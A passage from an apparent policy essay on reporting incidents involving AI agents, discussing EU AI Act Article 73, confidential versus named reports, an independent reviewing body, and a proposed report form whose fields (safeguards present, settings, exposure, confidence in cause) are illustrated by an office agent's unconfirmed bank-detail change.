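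The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says that Article 73 of the EU AI Act is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems that try to combine learning with accountability are rare, because people are reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that can fine them. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

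For AI agents, it would be sensible to keep reports of near misses and small losses confidential, and to require companies to report serious harm under their own names. The public version of a serious report could wait until other customers were protected, but it should include the cause and the evidence for it. If both kinds of report used the same fields, researchers could combine their totals.

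Bieringer and colleagues propose that a trustworthy, independent body receive the full confidential reports, check them and publish only what is safe. If a company couldn't share its model, for example, the body could confirm that the same attack works on a public one. They considered a government agency, but US funding for the CVE program nearly ran out in April 2025, which showed the risk of relying on one government. They also considered insurers, which have a legitimate interest in the data, but preferred a body with no stake in it.

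### The fields a report would need

None of these systems can measure how often missing safeguards cause incidents unless the reports contain the right facts. A short form could be enough. For the office agent, it might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Name and version of the agent and its model, on the day of the change | Other customers can check whether they run the same system |
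| Safeguards present | Confirmation: yes. Narrow permissions: no. Input filter: unknown | Nobody has to guess whether an unmentioned safeguard was missing |
| Settings, and the evidence for them | Confirmation covered new suppliers only, according to a configuration file saved the day before | Separates a misconfigured safeguard from an ineffective one |
| What each safeguard did | No confirmation screen appeared | Shows whether the safeguard ever came into play |
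| Standard | The office's policy of March 2026 required approval for every change to bank details | Shows why the setting counts as a failure |
| Exposure | The agent made 3,000 changes to bank details that year | Makes it possible to calculate a rate |
| Cause, and confidence in it | The setting. High confidence, because the corrected setting stopped the same change in a test | Separates tested causes from guesses |

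The form should offer a fixed list of safeguards, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. Otherwise people will report whichever safeguard they have in mind, which after a loss is usually the one that would have prevented it. The form should also allow several causes, since more than one fix might have prevented the loss.

Exposure is the field people are most likely to leave out. Suppose companies report eight thefts like the office's, four with full confirmation and four without. If agents made 80,000 changes to bank details with confirmation and 20,000 without it, thefts were four times as frequent without it (2 per 10,000 changes against 0.5), even though the counts are equal. These exposure totals must include companies that had no theft, which never fill in an incident form. The agents' vendors could often supply the totals, because vendors may know how many customers use each setting.

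Confidence in the reported cause needs a scale that different people will use in the same way. The highest level could require a test in which changing only the suspected cause prevents the harm. The next level would cover causes that the logs support but nobody has tested, followed by causes inferred from the circumstances, and finally "unknown". A company under pressure to explain itself may be reluctant to choose "unknown", so the form should let it send a first report without a cause and add one later. Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report.

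Long forms discourage people from reporting, but software could fill in most of this one. An application that runs an agent already has to store the agent's version, permissions and confirmation settings, so it could save a copy when someone reports an incident. The report can leave out private messages and customer records, as Ezell and colleagues recommend for sensitive logs, provided the company keeps them for an investigator who needs to check the cause.
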